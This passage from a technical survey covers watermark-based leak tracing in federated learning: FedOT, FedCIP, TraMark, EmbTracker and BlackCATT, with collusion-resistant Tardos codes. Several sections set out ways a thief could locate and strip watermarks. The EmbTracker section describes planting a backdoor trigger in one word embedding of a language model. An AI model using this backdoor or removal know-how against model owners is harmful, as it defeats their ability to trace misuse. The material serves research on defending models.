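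The group test filters out some of these cases. The stated false-positive rate at the 0.69 threshold is 0.1%, but the prefix has only 16 bits, so an image passes with 12 or more matches, which happens by chance 3.8% of the time. At that rate, a search through 10,000 unrelated pictures would produce about 380 accusations. Adding the 28-bit rule reduces the expected number to below 0.2.

An end-to-end test with 1,000 images from each of five clients shows the same weakness. The tracer matched 98.12% of the images to the right client. Because it had no "unknown" option, it attributed the other 1.88%, or 94 images, to innocent clients.

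Fernandez and colleagues did require a minimum match, 44 of 48 bits, when they traced 100,000 images to 1,000 separately marked generators, and they recorded no false accusations. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) attributes this to the high threshold, which also lowers the share of images that the tracer can identify as the number of users grows. *CLaW* (2026), another watermark for image generators, used the same threshold with a million registered users. In that test, 98.5% of traces were correct and the false-positive rate was 0.05%.

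A minimum matters even more when a thief has erased his own message but not the group's. In FedTracker's distillation test, tracing by the client messages alone would have picked an innocent client nine times out of ten. The trigger test would probably have ended most of those investigations, since WAFFLE's similar triggers survived distillation in only three of 20 runs. Karim and colleagues' tracer can return a finding of no certified evidence against anyone.

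### When clients average their copies

Two clients can also attack the suffix by averaging the weights of their decoders. Fernandez and colleagues found that the averaged decoder keeps every bit on which the two messages agree, while the other bits become random. The shared prefix should therefore survive, but about half the bits in each client's suffix should become random.

*FedOT* was tested against this attack with two and three colluding clients:

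| Copies averaged | Prefix bits correct | Suffix bits correct, by client | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94–95% | 91%, 88%, 90% | 20.6–20.8 |
| Two | 95% | 69%, 68% | 20.8 |
| Three | 96% | 58%, 68%, 65% | 21.0 |

The group can still prove that the model is its own, and the attack barely reduces image quality for the thieves. A match of 69% is 22 bits, and in a federation of 50, the closest-matching innocent client often matches at least that many by chance. Naming the client with the closest match would therefore often accuse the wrong one, while under the 28-bit rule usually nobody would be named.

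An intact prefix with a damaged suffix is a sign of collusion, but it doesn't identify the colluders. The tracer might identify them from several of the leaked model's images. Bits on which two colluders agree should read the same in every image, while the others vary, so the tracer could compare only the stable bits with each client's suffix. Two random suffixes agree in about 16 places, and an innocent client matches all 16 with a probability of one in 65,536. Three colluders agree in only about eight places, which an innocent client matches with a probability of one in 256, and four agree in about four. Fernandez and colleagues suggest replacing random messages with codes designed to resist collusion.

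## Tracing by participation records: FedCIP

FedTracker and FedOT can identify a leaker because the server writes a different message into each client's copy. A server that handles only encrypted updates can't do this and has to send every client the same model. *FedCIP* (Liang and Wang, 2023) proposed a way to trace leaks in this setting. Every few rounds, the clients write a new mark into the shared model, and the server records which clients took part. The mark in a leaked copy shows when that copy was made. If a thief leaks several copies, the tracer looks for the client that appears in all the matching records.

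Their server follows the procedure but is curious about the clients' data. Their thief trains like any other client but keeps leaking models.

### One cycle of marking

Liang and Wang group the training rounds into cycles of one or more rounds:

1. Before training, the server divides the model's parameters into $K$ regions and assigns one to each client at random. With a million parameters and ten clients, each region has 100,000. The client picks the positions for its message and keeps them throughout.
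2. The server selects a share $c$ of the clients. The same clients train in every round of the cycle.
3. After training on its own data, each selected client writes a short message into its region, with one bit per weight. A positive weight stands for 1 and a negative weight for 0.
4. The server averages the models and records who took part. For the next cycle, it makes a new selection, and the selected clients write new messages.

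The messages of one cycle, joined end to end, form its federated mark. With eight clients and ten bits each, it has 80 bits.

Because the regions are separate, two clients never need opposite signs from the same weight, the conflict that limits FedIPR. FedCIP also uses ordinary weights, which far outnumber normalisation scales. The smallest network that Liang and Wang tested has 199,210 parameters, enough for almost 20,000 ten-bit messages.

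In the first round of a cycle, a client has to overwrite its old message quickly. If $w$ is a weight, $s$ its current sign and $b$ the intended sign (both +1 or −1), the client sends

$$\tilde w=w+\beta\,(b-s)$$

A weight with the right sign does not change, and one with the wrong sign moves by $2\beta$. In later rounds of the cycle, the client sets each marked weight to $\alpha b$.

Suppose five clients with equal amounts of data take part, $\beta=0.5$, and one client needs to make a weight of 0.03 negative. It sends 0.03 − 1 = −0.97, while the other four send about 0.03. The average is −0.17, so the weight encodes the right bit. With $\beta=0.1$ the average would be −0.01, and a weight that started at 0.05 would stay positive. Averaging shrinks the change, so $\beta$ has to grow with the number of clients per cycle.

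### From a leaked model to its cycle

The tracer needs the leaked model's weights so that it can compare their signs at the recorded positions with the federated mark of each cycle. An unrelated model matches at least 76 of 80 bits with probability about $10^{-18}$, so even a search through thousands of cycles should produce no false match.

*Who Leaked the Model?* (2023) objects that marks written by clients can't identify a leaker, because the leaker won't verify its own mark. The objection is weak against FedCIP, because if one of eight clients withholds its message, the other seven still supply 70 bits, which is more than enough to recognise the cycle.

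Old messages are a bigger complication, because a client that isn't selected for the next cycle doesn't replace its message, and the next model still contains it. With 100 clients and ten selected per cycle, there is a 33% chance that the next selection includes none of the previous ten, in which case the new model carries two complete federated marks. The tracer should therefore choose the latest cycle whose mark matches, since an older model can match a later mark only by chance.

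The tracer also needs the right list of suspects. FedCIP's suspects are the clients that took part in the cycle whose watermark matches the leaked model. But in ordinary federated averaging, a client receives a model before training it, so the first model it gets in a cycle carries the previous cycle's mark. A client that leaks this model may be missing from the previous cycle's list, and the tracer would then clear it. With one-round cycles, the tracer should use the list for the following cycle. With longer cycles, clients on either list could have had a copy. In the federation of 100, including both lists raises the number of suspects per leak from ten to about 19.

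### How many leaks it takes

A single leak leaves everyone on the list under suspicion. After a second leak from another cycle, only clients on both lists remain. Liang and Wang estimate the number of suspects after $n$ leaks as $c^nK$ and treat the leaker as identified once

$$c^nK\leq1$$

With ten clients and $c=0.5$, four leaks give $10\times0.5^4=0.625$, so they conclude that a thief is caught after four leaks on average.

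This formula treats the leaker's presence on each list as a matter of chance. If the lists are right, the leaker is on all of them, so $c^nK$ is roughly the average number of innocent clients who also remain under suspicion. With $K=100$ and $c=0.1$, two leaks give exactly 1, which meets the condition but still leaves about one innocent client under suspicion. Three leaks leave about 0.1 innocent clients.

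An exact count is slightly lower because the leaker takes up one of the ten places on each list. The table assumes correct lists, a fresh random selection for each cycle and leaks from different cycles.

| Leaks | Innocent suspects left, 10 clients, 5 per cycle | Chance that only the leaker is left | Innocent suspects left, 100 clients, 10 per cycle | Chance that only the leaker is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
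| 1 | 4 | 0% | 9 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 4% | 0.82 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 37% | 0.07 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 68% | 0.007 | 99% |

The condition is too weak to justify accusing anyone in either federation. Four leaks satisfy it in the smaller one, although at least one innocent suspect remains about a third of the time. In the larger one, two leaks are enough, and at least one innocent suspect remains more than half the time.

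Liang and Wang also put the thief's chance of being caught in the smaller federation at 50% after one leak, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. These are roughly the chances that the lists have cleared a given innocent client. After one leak, five suspects remain, and the tracer can't tell which one is the thief.

### When the records mislead

The calculation assumes that the same client leaked every copy. Suppose instead that two clients in the federation of 100 leak one model each. The two lists then share about one client on average, and that client is usually innocent. If the lists share no one, an investigator can tell that something is wrong, but a single shared client would look like the leaker. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues point out that one participant could pose as two clients. That participant could alternate between the two identities so that neither appears on every list.

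Selection also has to be random and partial. Hospitals and banks usually form federations of two to a hundred members, and *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) notes that each member is expected to take part throughout. If they all do, $c=1$, every list is the same, and no number of leaks narrows down the suspects. Such a federation could deliberately leave out some members in each cycle, but it would train on less data per round.

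With phones, by contrast, a second leak from the same client may never come. *FedFOR* (2022) notes that in the largest federations the server is likely to contact a given client once or at most a few times. Phone availability also follows daily patterns rather than chance, as *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) mentions, so two phones that charge overnight in the same time zone will appear together on more lists than the formula predicts.

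FedCIP therefore suits federations of intermediate size, in which clients take part often but not always.

The server supplies the participation records. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) shows how a dishonest server can fill a round with clients it controls. In the paper's remedy, each client uses its secret key and public information to compute whether it takes part, and attaches a proof that other participants can check. This made rounds less than 10% longer. The remedy was designed to protect privacy, but the same proofs could make FedCIP's records harder to falsify.

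### Accuracy, detection and removal

Liang and Wang tested the mark with ten clients, five selected at a time, and two local training passes per round. They trained a simple fully connected network, a small convolutional network and ResNet-18 on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. Clients had either an even mix of classes or only two to five classes each. In both cases, marked and unmarked models had similar accuracy throughout training. Longer messages made little difference within the range they tried.

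They also varied the settings for writing the mark and averaged 50 detections:

| Setting | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| A new mark every round | 99% |
| Longer cycles | Close to 100% |
| $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.1 | 100% |
| $\alpha$ around 0.5 | Falls rapidly |
| $\beta=0.1$ | Lower |
| $\beta$ from 0.5 to 20 | Rises to 100% |

Averaging explains the poor settings. With five clients, $\beta=0.1$ shifts a weight by only 0.04, which is too little to change many signs. A large $\alpha$ leaves marked weights so far from zero that the next message can't replace them, since reversing a weight of 0.5 takes a $\beta$ above 1.25.

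To test whether the watermark could be removed, Liang and Wang zeroed up to half of the weights, starting with the smallest. Detection fell by no more than five percentage points. After 50 rounds of further training, detection was still 100%. This durability helps prove ownership, but it also suggests that old messages will remain readable in later models.

The tests don't include an attack that compares successive models. With $\beta=0.5$ and five clients, a changed bit moves its weight by 0.2 in the first round of a cycle, probably much further than ordinary training moves it. About half the bits change with each new message, but their positions stay the same. A thief who receives several models could therefore find most of the marked weights by looking for repeated jumps. Ten clients with ten bits each mark only 100 weights, and setting these to zero would hardly affect a network with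 over a million. A client could make its mark harder to find by choosing new positions in every cycle, but this would make the records longer.

None of the experiments simulated the tracing itself. Evidence that the federated mark is readable supports the first step, identifying the cycle, but only the calculation supports identifying one client from several cycles.

### Privacy now, a name later

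FedCIP lets a federation hide individual updates from the server and still trace some leaks. Hiding them can improve privacy considerably, since Jiang and colleagues report that inversion attacks on a single client's update can work even after 15,000 local training steps.

FedCIP's drawback is a delay in tracing that the thief controls. A scheme that gives each client a unique copy can identify the leaker from one model, as *Who Leaked the Model?* did correctly in tests with up to 600 clients. In FedCIP, a thief in the federation of 100 is selected for one cycle in ten. Even if it leaks a model each time, three leaks take about 30 cycles, or 90 rounds if each cycle has three. The group also has to find every leaked copy and obtain its weights.

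Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2024), in *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing*, raise the most serious objection, which is that the culprit may leak only one sufficiently good snapshot. The tracer would then have a list of suspects and no way to shorten it. If the culprit waits for the finished model, which the server normally sends to all clients, that list contains every client.

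Participation records can also undermine the privacy FedCIP is meant to preserve. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) showed that if secure aggregation lets the server read each round's sum, the server can combine sums from several rounds to recover individual updates. Suppose clients 1 and 2 send updates that add up to 0.7, clients 2 and 3 later reach 0.8, and clients 1 and 3 reach 0.5. If the updates have barely changed between rounds, client 1's is about (0.7 + 0.5 − 0.8) / 2 = 0.2. When clients are selected at random, the number of rounds needed to recover all the individual models grows only in proportion to the number of clients. Homomorphic encryption prevents this attack as long as the server can't decrypt the sums.

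To remedy this, So and colleagues divide the clients into fixed batches whose members always take part together or not at all. This prevents the server from separating the updates within a batch, but it also prevents FedCIP from identifying which member of a batch leaked the model. With batches of three, at least two innocent clients would remain under suspicion after any number of leaks.

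## Tracing through queries alone: TraMark and EmbTracker

FedCIP and FedTracker can identify a leaker only if the investigator can read the suspect model's weights, and a thief who sells only the model's answers has no reason to reveal them. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues note that some schemes first prove ownership with a shared black-box mark, in the hope that this will eventually give the investigator access to the weights. If it doesn't, the group knows that a member leaked the model but not who, and the resulting distrust can end the collaboration.

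Two schemes avoid this by giving each client's copy its own secret triggers. TraMark (Xu et al., ICLR 2026) marks image classifiers, and *EmbTracker* (March 2026) marks language models. In both schemes, the server puts each client's mark in parameters that it excludes from averaging.

### Why separate trigger sets aren't enough

*Who Leaked the Model?* tested the obvious approach with 100 clients on CIFAR-10. The server assigned each client a different patch of 4 × 4 pixels and trained that client's copy of the model to give a fixed label to any image with the patch. After four rounds of marking, tracing identified the right client less than 13% of the time, and accuracy fell further with more rounds.

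CIFAR-10 has only ten labels, so ten clients shared each one. A tracer that recovered only the label and guessed among those ten would be right 10% of the time, so the patches contributed almost nothing. Among the last ten clients in one run, the tracer got eight wrong, and in seven of those cases it named another client with the correct client's label.

Averaging blurs the marks further, because the next global model contains a faint trace of every client's mark and the server writes each new mark on top of this mixture. The server can rewrite white-box marks from scratch every round, because many settings of the weights hold the same message without changing what the model does. But a black-box mark has to change the model's answers, and Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found that rewriting one every round often makes the model forget its main task or leaves the mark too weak to detect. *Harmless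 Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning* reports that when clients choose their own triggers, a conflict between two marks can stop the model from learning either.

The remedy in *Who Leaked the Model?* gives every client its own label by replacing the classifier's last layer with a secret decoder during marking. This raised tracing accuracy from 6% to 100% after one round. But the tracer also has to put the decoder into the suspect model, which an ordinary query interface doesn't allow.

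### What counts as traceable in TraMark

Xu and colleagues define traceability by comparing how the clients' copies answer the triggers. For an input $x$, client $i$'s copy produces a list of probabilities $p_i(x)$, one for each label. The copies are traceable if, for every client $i$ and every other client $j$,

$$\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{x\in T_i}D\big(p_i(x),\,p_j(x)\big)>\sigma$$

Here $T_i$ is client $i$'s trigger set, $D$ measures how much two lists of probabilities differ, and $\sigma$ is a chosen threshold. Two marks conflict if the average difference is $\sigma$ or less on either client's triggers.

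Xu and colleagues measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical lists. Suppose there are two labels, and client A's copy gives the intended label a probability of 0.9. If client B's copy gives it 0.1, the divergence is $0.9\ln 9+0.1\ln\tfrac19\approx1.76$. If B's copy also gives it 0.9, the divergence is 0 and the marks conflict.

The definition compares the federation's copies only with each other, so a federation can satisfy it and still accuse a client over an outside model that nobody stole.

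### One per cent of the weights stays out of the average

TraMark works as follows:

1. For the first half of training, the server uses ordinary federated averaging and writes no marks.
2. It then reserves the 1% of weights with the smallest absolute values, which are probably the least important for the task. This choice is final.
3. In every later round, it averages the clients' updates only for the other 99%. In the reserved weights, each client's copy keeps that client's own update.
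4. It trains each copy for five steps on the client's 100 triggers, changing only the reserved weights.

With $\theta_i$ for client $i$'s current copy, $\Delta_i$ for its update and $n$ for the number of clients, step 3 is

$$\tilde\theta_i=\theta_i+\mathbf{M}_m\odot\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Delta_j+\mathbf{M}_w\odot\Delta_i$$

The mask $\mathbf{M}_w$ is 1 for reserved weights and 0 for all others, $\mathbf{M}_m$ is the reverse, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

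Suppose there are two clients, A and B, and a model with four weights, the last two of which are reserved. Suppose also that a copy of the model responds to A's triggers when the third weight minus the fourth is above 0.1, and to B's triggers when this difference is below −0.1.

| | Client A | Client B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked copy the server sends | (0.80, −0.60, **0.10, −0.10**) | (0.80, −0.60, **−0.10, 0.10**) |
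| Client's update | (0.04, −0.02, −0.01, 0.02) | (0.02, 0.04, 0.02, −0.01) |
| Next copy with plain averaging | (0.83, −0.59, **0.005, 0.005**) | The same |
| Next copy with TraMark, before step 4 | (0.83, −0.59, **0.09, −0.08**) | (0.83, −0.59, **−0.08, 0.09**) |

Plain averaging brings the difference to zero, so neither mark works. With TraMark, the difference is 0.17 for A and −0.17 for B, and both clients still get the same averaged values for the first two weights. Local training has weakened the marks slightly, and step 4 repairs this.

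The triggers come from a different kind of data than the main task. In the CIFAR-10 tests, client 3's triggers were handwritten threes, which its copy of the model had to classify as cats (class 3). The tracer queries a suspect model with all ten digits and names the client whose digit most often gets the intended class.

### Tracing rates and accuracy

Xu and colleagues trained classifiers for four image datasets with ten clients, using even and uneven data and three runs of each. The tracer correctly identified 239 of the 240 copies (99.58%). Classification accuracy was on average 0.54 percentage points lower than without marks. The largest losses were 1.4 points on Fashion-MNIST with even data and 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 with uneven data.

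In the same tests, FedTracker identified only 60% of copies on CIFAR-10 with even data and 50% with uneven data, although its tracer could read the weights. This contradicts the perfect results reported by Shao and colleagues and by Karim and colleagues, so the comparison may depend on details of the set-up.

Tracing was also perfect with 50 clients on Tiny-ImageNet, even when only a fifth of them trained in each round, and with 100 clients on the much larger ImageNet-1k. Xu and colleagues don't give the accuracy of unmarked models for these larger tests.

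Reserving weights lowers accuracy somewhat because those weights no longer learn from the other clients' data. The loss is small if the region is small. With 5% of the weights reserved, tracing was perfect and accuracy was half a point lower than with 1%. With only 0.5%, the tracing rate fell to 84%. The tracing rate also depends on the number of triggers, and was only 54% with 50 per client.

Choosing the region too early lowers accuracy more, because the size of a weight before training is random and unrelated to its importance. Without the unmarked first half of training, accuracy on uneven data was 4.65 points lower.

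But this delay leaves every copy from the first half of training unmarked. The model may already be worth stealing by then, especially if the task is easy enough to learn in a few rounds. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues left TraMark out of their comparison partly for this reason. The server could start marking earlier and accept some loss of accuracy, or use a shared mark like WAFFLE's in the meantime.

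With ten clients, marking took only 0.7 seconds longer per round than the 6.15 seconds that WAFFLE's single mark needed.

### Too few labels, and a tracer that always names someone

TraMark needs a separate label for each client, so a ten-class model can serve only ten clients. Xu and colleagues suggest adding outputs before training starts. When they extended a CIFAR-10 classifier from ten outputs to 20, tracing remained perfect and accuracy was 0.34 points below that of an unmarked model. However, a thief could delete the extra outputs, since no customer needs them. Clients whose marks used those outputs would then be untraceable.

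False accusations are also a risk. Xu and colleagues put the false-positive rate at $1/r$ for a model with $r$ labels, or 10% for CIFAR-10. This is the chance that an unrelated model points to one particular client. With ten clients and ten labels, one digit always has the highest score, so the test will always match the model to some client.

A minimum score would help, but the usual calculation for 100 independent triggers doesn't apply because all of client 3's triggers are threes, and an unrelated classifier might well mistake most of them for the same animal. The server should set the minimum by testing many unrelated models.

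### Removing TraMark's marks

Neither thirty more passes of training nor pruning 30% to 70% of the weights affected tracing much. The pruning result is surprising because the server had reserved the smallest weights for the watermark, and pruning removes the smallest weights first. Presumably the marked weights grew during later training. Xu and colleagues argue that the marks are closely coupled with the main task.

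Compressing the weights to 8 bits lowered the tracing rate from 99.2% to 98.3%. The reported 2.1-point accuracy loss seems to be an averaging error, since the figures for the four datasets give a loss of 0.1 points.

RNP, a method for removing backdoors, did more damage. On CIFAR-10 it reduced tracing from 100% to 90% and accuracy from 88.6% to 85.1%. On Fashion-MNIST it reduced tracing from 96.7% to 70%, but accuracy fell by almost 18 points. On CIFAR-100 tracing stayed at 100%.

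In all these tests, the thief doesn't know which weights are reserved. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that two clients could find out by comparing their copies, because only the reserved weights differ. In the example above, A and B would see that the mark is in the last two weights.

A single client can probably find the reserved weights too, by comparing the values it sent to the server with those it got back. The server returns ordinary weights with values based on everyone's updates, but it returns reserved weights with the client's own values, changed only by the five marking steps. In the example, A sends (0.84, −0.62, 0.09, −0.08), and the server's copy for A before those steps is (0.83, −0.59, 0.09, −0.08), with the last two values unchanged. The server's step size in the experiments was a hundredth of the clients', so the marking steps wouldn't hide the pattern unless the trigger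 gradients were much larger. Some ordinary weights will also come back almost unchanged by chance, but these will differ each round, so a few rounds should be enough to tell them from the reserved weights.

The client could then set the reserved weights to zero, or to their values in the last unmarked copy. This would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. The other 99% of the weights are the same for all clients and work with every client's reserved values, so they can't depend heavily on any one client's values.

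Xu and colleagues suggest making the other weights differ between clients as well. This would hinder clients that compare copies, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a client that compares what it sent with what it received.

### EmbTracker hides the mark in one word

A language model looks up each word or part of a word in a table to get a list of numbers, called its embedding vector. Llama-2-7B's table, for example, has 32,000 entries of 4,096 numbers each. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a text classifier by changing the vector of one rare word. The classifier's answers for text without that word are unchanged.

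EmbTracker uses this technique to mark copies:

1. Each client signs a message with its private key. The server puts the signature through a hash function, which picks the client's trigger word from the vocabulary. The server also has a trigger word of its own.
2. The server inserts its own trigger word into some sentences and pairs them with a preset output. It trains only that word's vector until the word produces the output.
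3. Before sending a copy to a client, the server moves the trained vector to that client's trigger word and restores the original vector of its own word.
4. The clients fine-tune their copies, and the server averages their updates.

In a toy model with two numbers per word, the trained vector might be (1.4, −1.1):

| Word | Public model | Client A's copy | Client B's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.2) |
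| cf | (0.1, −0.3) | **(1.4, −1.1)** | (0.1, −0.3) |
| mn | (−0.2, 0.1) | (−0.2, 0.1) | **(1.4, −1.1)** |

If a question contains "cf", only A's copy should respond with the preset output.

Averaging doesn't affect the marks because clients usually fine-tune large models with parameter-efficient methods, which leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones. LoRA, the most common method, adds small matrices alongside the existing weight matrices, while prefix tuning adds trainable vectors that the model processes before the text. Clients upload only these additions, so the trigger vectors in their frozen embedding tables don't enter the average.

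After averaging, the server also trains the added weights on sentences that contain its own trigger word, again without changing the table. This strengthens the response to the trained vector in every copy.

To trace a leak, the server inserts each client's trigger word into a set of ordinary inputs. It identifies a client only if at least 90% of the answers for that client's word contain the preset output and the rate for every other client's word is below 90%. Otherwise it reports no match, which TraMark's tracer cannot do.

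### Results on language models

The main tests covered eleven datasets with ten clients and 20 rounds. The models were BERT, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also takes images. The table shows results for six of the tasks, with data divided evenly among the clients. The last two columns give the share of trigger queries that produced the preset output, not the share of leakers identified.

| Task | Accuracy, no mark | Accuracy, EmbTracker | Triggers answered as intended, EmbTracker | The same, TraMark |
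|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 96.4% | 96.1% | 100% | – |
| Yahoo (topics) | 72.4% | 72.1% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| FreebaseQA (trivia) | 54.1% | 52.7% | 99.9% | 90.1% |
| CoQA (conversation) | 71.5% | 71.7% | 98.2% | 90.5% |
| OK-VQA (questions about images) | 49.7% | 46.3% | 96.1% | 83.4% |
| OCR-VQA (text in images) | 75.9% | 74.3% | 99.2% | 94.8% |

TraMark has no result for SST-2 because the dataset has only two labels, too few for ten clients. Its 83.4% on OK-VQA is below the 90% threshold, but TraMark's own rule is to pick the highest score, which might still identify the right client.

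With EmbTracker, at least 95% of trigger queries succeeded on all eleven datasets, for even and uneven data. On the two datasets with detailed results, FreebaseQA and Natural Questions, a copy responded to other clients' triggers less than 10% of the time. The marks also worked with Llama-3.2-3B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, with LoRA and prefix tuning, and with three alternatives to federated averaging.

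Accuracy usually fell by less than two points, but it fell by 3.4 points on OK-VQA. Changing a rare word's vector can't affect text without that word, so any real loss must come from the server's extra training of the shared weights.

The success rate stayed above or close to 90% in almost all cases after further training by a thief. It stayed above 95% after the model was compressed, and remained high after up to 30% of the weights were pruned. Heavier pruning made the model less accurate than it had been before fine-tuning. When a client added a second mark in the same way, the original mark still worked 98.4% of the time and the new one 99.7%.

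This last result is a problem for tracing, because if the second mark uses another client's trigger word, two clients pass the threshold and the tracer returns no match. *EmbTracker* proposes registering the triggers with a timestamp, so that the earliest one counts. That would not resolve this case, because both clients' triggers would be equally old.

### A fresh download removes EmbTracker's mark

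If the stolen model was built on a public one such as Llama, a thief can remove the mark without finding it. He downloads a clean copy of the public model and attaches the weights that the federation added. The result differs from the stolen copy only in the trigger word's vector, so it performs just as well on ordinary text, but the tracer should find nothing. FedOT's server guards against a similar swap of decoders, but EmbTracker has no such protection.

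The thief can also find the trigger word by comparing his table with the public one, since every other row is the same. Even when fine-tuning changes all the vectors, the trigger can stand out. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, compared backdoored BERT models with the public original and divided the size of each word's change by the logarithm of its frequency. In one example, the trigger word scored 0.44 and all other words below 0.1. Their defence resets the vectors of the 200 highest-scoring words to their original values.

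*EmbTracker*'s robustness tests don't include either attack. The server could prevent both attacks by starting from a private model. Two clients could still compare their tables and find both trigger words, but *EmbTracker* assumes that clients don't collude.

It also assumes that they don't know about the watermark. This is hard to reconcile with its first step, in which every client supplies a signature. A client that has read the paper and knows which hash function the server uses can work out its own trigger word.

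### What the server has to see

TraMark's server needs each client's individual update for the reserved weights. This rules out secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. Xu and colleagues accept that clients are not anonymous to the server and argue that tracing makes this unavoidable.

EmbTracker's design suggests that the loss is partly avoidable. Its server has to know which copy each client received, but it needs only the average of the clients' updates, because the marks are in a table that clients never send back. EmbTracker could therefore probably work with secure aggregation, though not with encryption that also hides the average. TraMark's server might also be able to work from the average alone if it discarded the clients' changes to the reserved weights and kept the values it last set, but the marks would then have to work without those changes.

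Both schemes depend on an honest server, because the server holds every client's mark and could write any of them into a copy it leaked itself. EmbTracker's signatures show that a trigger word belongs to a particular client, but not who put the trained vector there. An accused client could therefore claim that the server had framed it, and the query results alone couldn't prove otherwise.

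## Tracing when clients collude: BlackCATT

TraMark and EmbTracker both assume that a thief works alone. But two clients can average the weights of their copies. This takes no training data and hardly any computing time, and the merged model works about as well as either copy. In FedOT's collusion test, this attack scrambled the bits that identify each client, and it would also mix the reserved weights that hold TraMark's marks. BlackCATT, published by Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues in February 2026, is designed to identify at least one colluder from the merged model's answers alone.

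### Codes against pirates who compare copies

Collusion was a problem before neural networks were watermarked. *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) addressed broadcasts and databases restricted to authorised users. It gave each subscriber a different set of decryption keys, so that a pirate decoder could be traced to the subscriber who supplied its keys, but several subscribers could still combine their keys. Film distributors later faced the same attack. They hid a different string of symbols in each customer's copy, with one symbol in each of many scenes, and customers who compared their copies could see where the strings differed.

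A collusion-resistant code assigns the strings so that a mixed copy can still be traced to at least one of the customers who made it. The length of Boneh and Shaw's code from the 1990s grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders. *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) reduced this to the square and proved that no code can be shorter by more than a constant factor.

His own constant was large. To resist ten colluders, with a one-in-a-million chance of accusing any given innocent customer, his formula requires 140,000 positions. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, showed that about a fifth of that length is enough in typical cases. For a later version with symbols 0 and 1, the analysis that Simone and Škorić (2011), in *Asymptotically false-positive-maximizing attack on non-binary Tardos codes*, use gives an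 approximate length of

$$m\approx\frac{\pi^2}{2}\,c^2\ln\frac1\varepsilon$$

for $c$ colluders and a false-accusation probability of $\varepsilon$ per innocent customer. Two colluders require about 273 positions and ten require about 6,800. A film can hold roughly seven bits per minute, so a two-hour film has room for 840, enough against three colluders.

All these results depend on the marking assumption that colluders can change only the positions where their copies differ. A code also needs a rule for what colluders can put there, and the strictest rule limits them to symbols that at least one of them received. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues use "marking assumption" for both rules together. In their setting, a merged model's output for a trigger must be a label that the server assigned to one of the colluders.

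Tardos draws the symbols at random, with secret probabilities that differ from position to position. Suppose instead that 0 and 1 were equally likely everywhere and that three customers colluded. They would agree at a quarter of the positions, where they can't change the symbol. At the other positions, they could choose the symbol that only one of them received. Each colluder would then match the pirate copy at $\tfrac14+\tfrac34\times\tfrac13=\tfrac12$ of the positions, as often as an innocent customer does. If 1 has a probability of only 0.1, the three agree at 73% of the positions, and when the pirate copy contains a 1, few innocent customers share it. Since the colluders don't know the probabilities, they can't adapt their choices to them.

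### How suspicion adds up

BlackCATT replaces scenes with triggers and symbols with the classifier's labels. All copies use the same triggers. For each trigger, the server draws a secret probability for every label, then uses these probabilities to draw one label for each client.

When the tracer queries a suspect model with trigger $i$ and gets the label $\hat y_i$, client $j$'s score changes by

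$$S_{ji}=\begin{cases}\sqrt{(1-p)/p} & \text{if } \hat y_i \text{ is client } j\text{'s label}\\[2pt] -\sqrt{p/(1-p)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the secret probability of the label that the model gave.

| Probability of the label | Client has this label | Client has another label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +9.95 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | +3 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | +0.33 | −3 |

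Sharing a rare label is much stronger evidence than sharing a common one. For an innocent client, gains and losses average to zero. At a probability of 0.1, the average is $0.1\times3-0.9\times0.33=0$, and the variance is $0.1\times9+0.9\times0.11=1$. Simone and Škorić note that no other weights give both a zero average and a variance of 1. After 250 queries, an innocent client's score is therefore typically within about $\sqrt{250}\approx16$ of zero. The three colluders above, who always chose the minority symbol, gain nothing at a probability of 0.5, but at 0.1 each gains 0.38 per position on average.

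The tracer accuses a client whose total passes a threshold that rises with the number of queries $t$:

$$Z(t)=L\left(\frac{1}{3\sqrt\tau}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{9\tau}+\frac{2t}{L}}\right),\qquad L=\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the accepted probability of accusing an innocent client and $\tau$ is the smallest probability of any label. The threshold comes from the analysis in *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited* (Oosterwijk and Skoric, 2012), which uses the Bernstein inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers. With BlackCATT's setting of $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and ten labels ($\tau=0.01$), the threshold is 141 after 250 queries.

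Suppose all ten labels are equally likely. A lone leaker whose copy outputs the intended label for every trigger gains 3 points per query and passes the threshold on the 34th query. If two clients merge their copies and the merged model outputs one of their two labels at random, each client gains 1.5 points per query on average and passes after about 74 queries. But if half of the merged model's outputs are labels that neither client had, the average gain drops to 0.58 points, and the tracer needs about 240 of its 250 triggers.

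The tracer stops querying as soon as any client's score passes the threshold, because each query exposes a trigger to the operator of the stolen model, who can record it and train the model to answer it differently. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023) call this a spoil attack in *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*. Sharing triggers between clients also reduces the number of queries, since each answer changes every client's score.

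### What averaging does to a trigger

Averaging two neural networks can produce an output that neither network produced, whereas each scene in a film spliced from two copies always comes from one of them.

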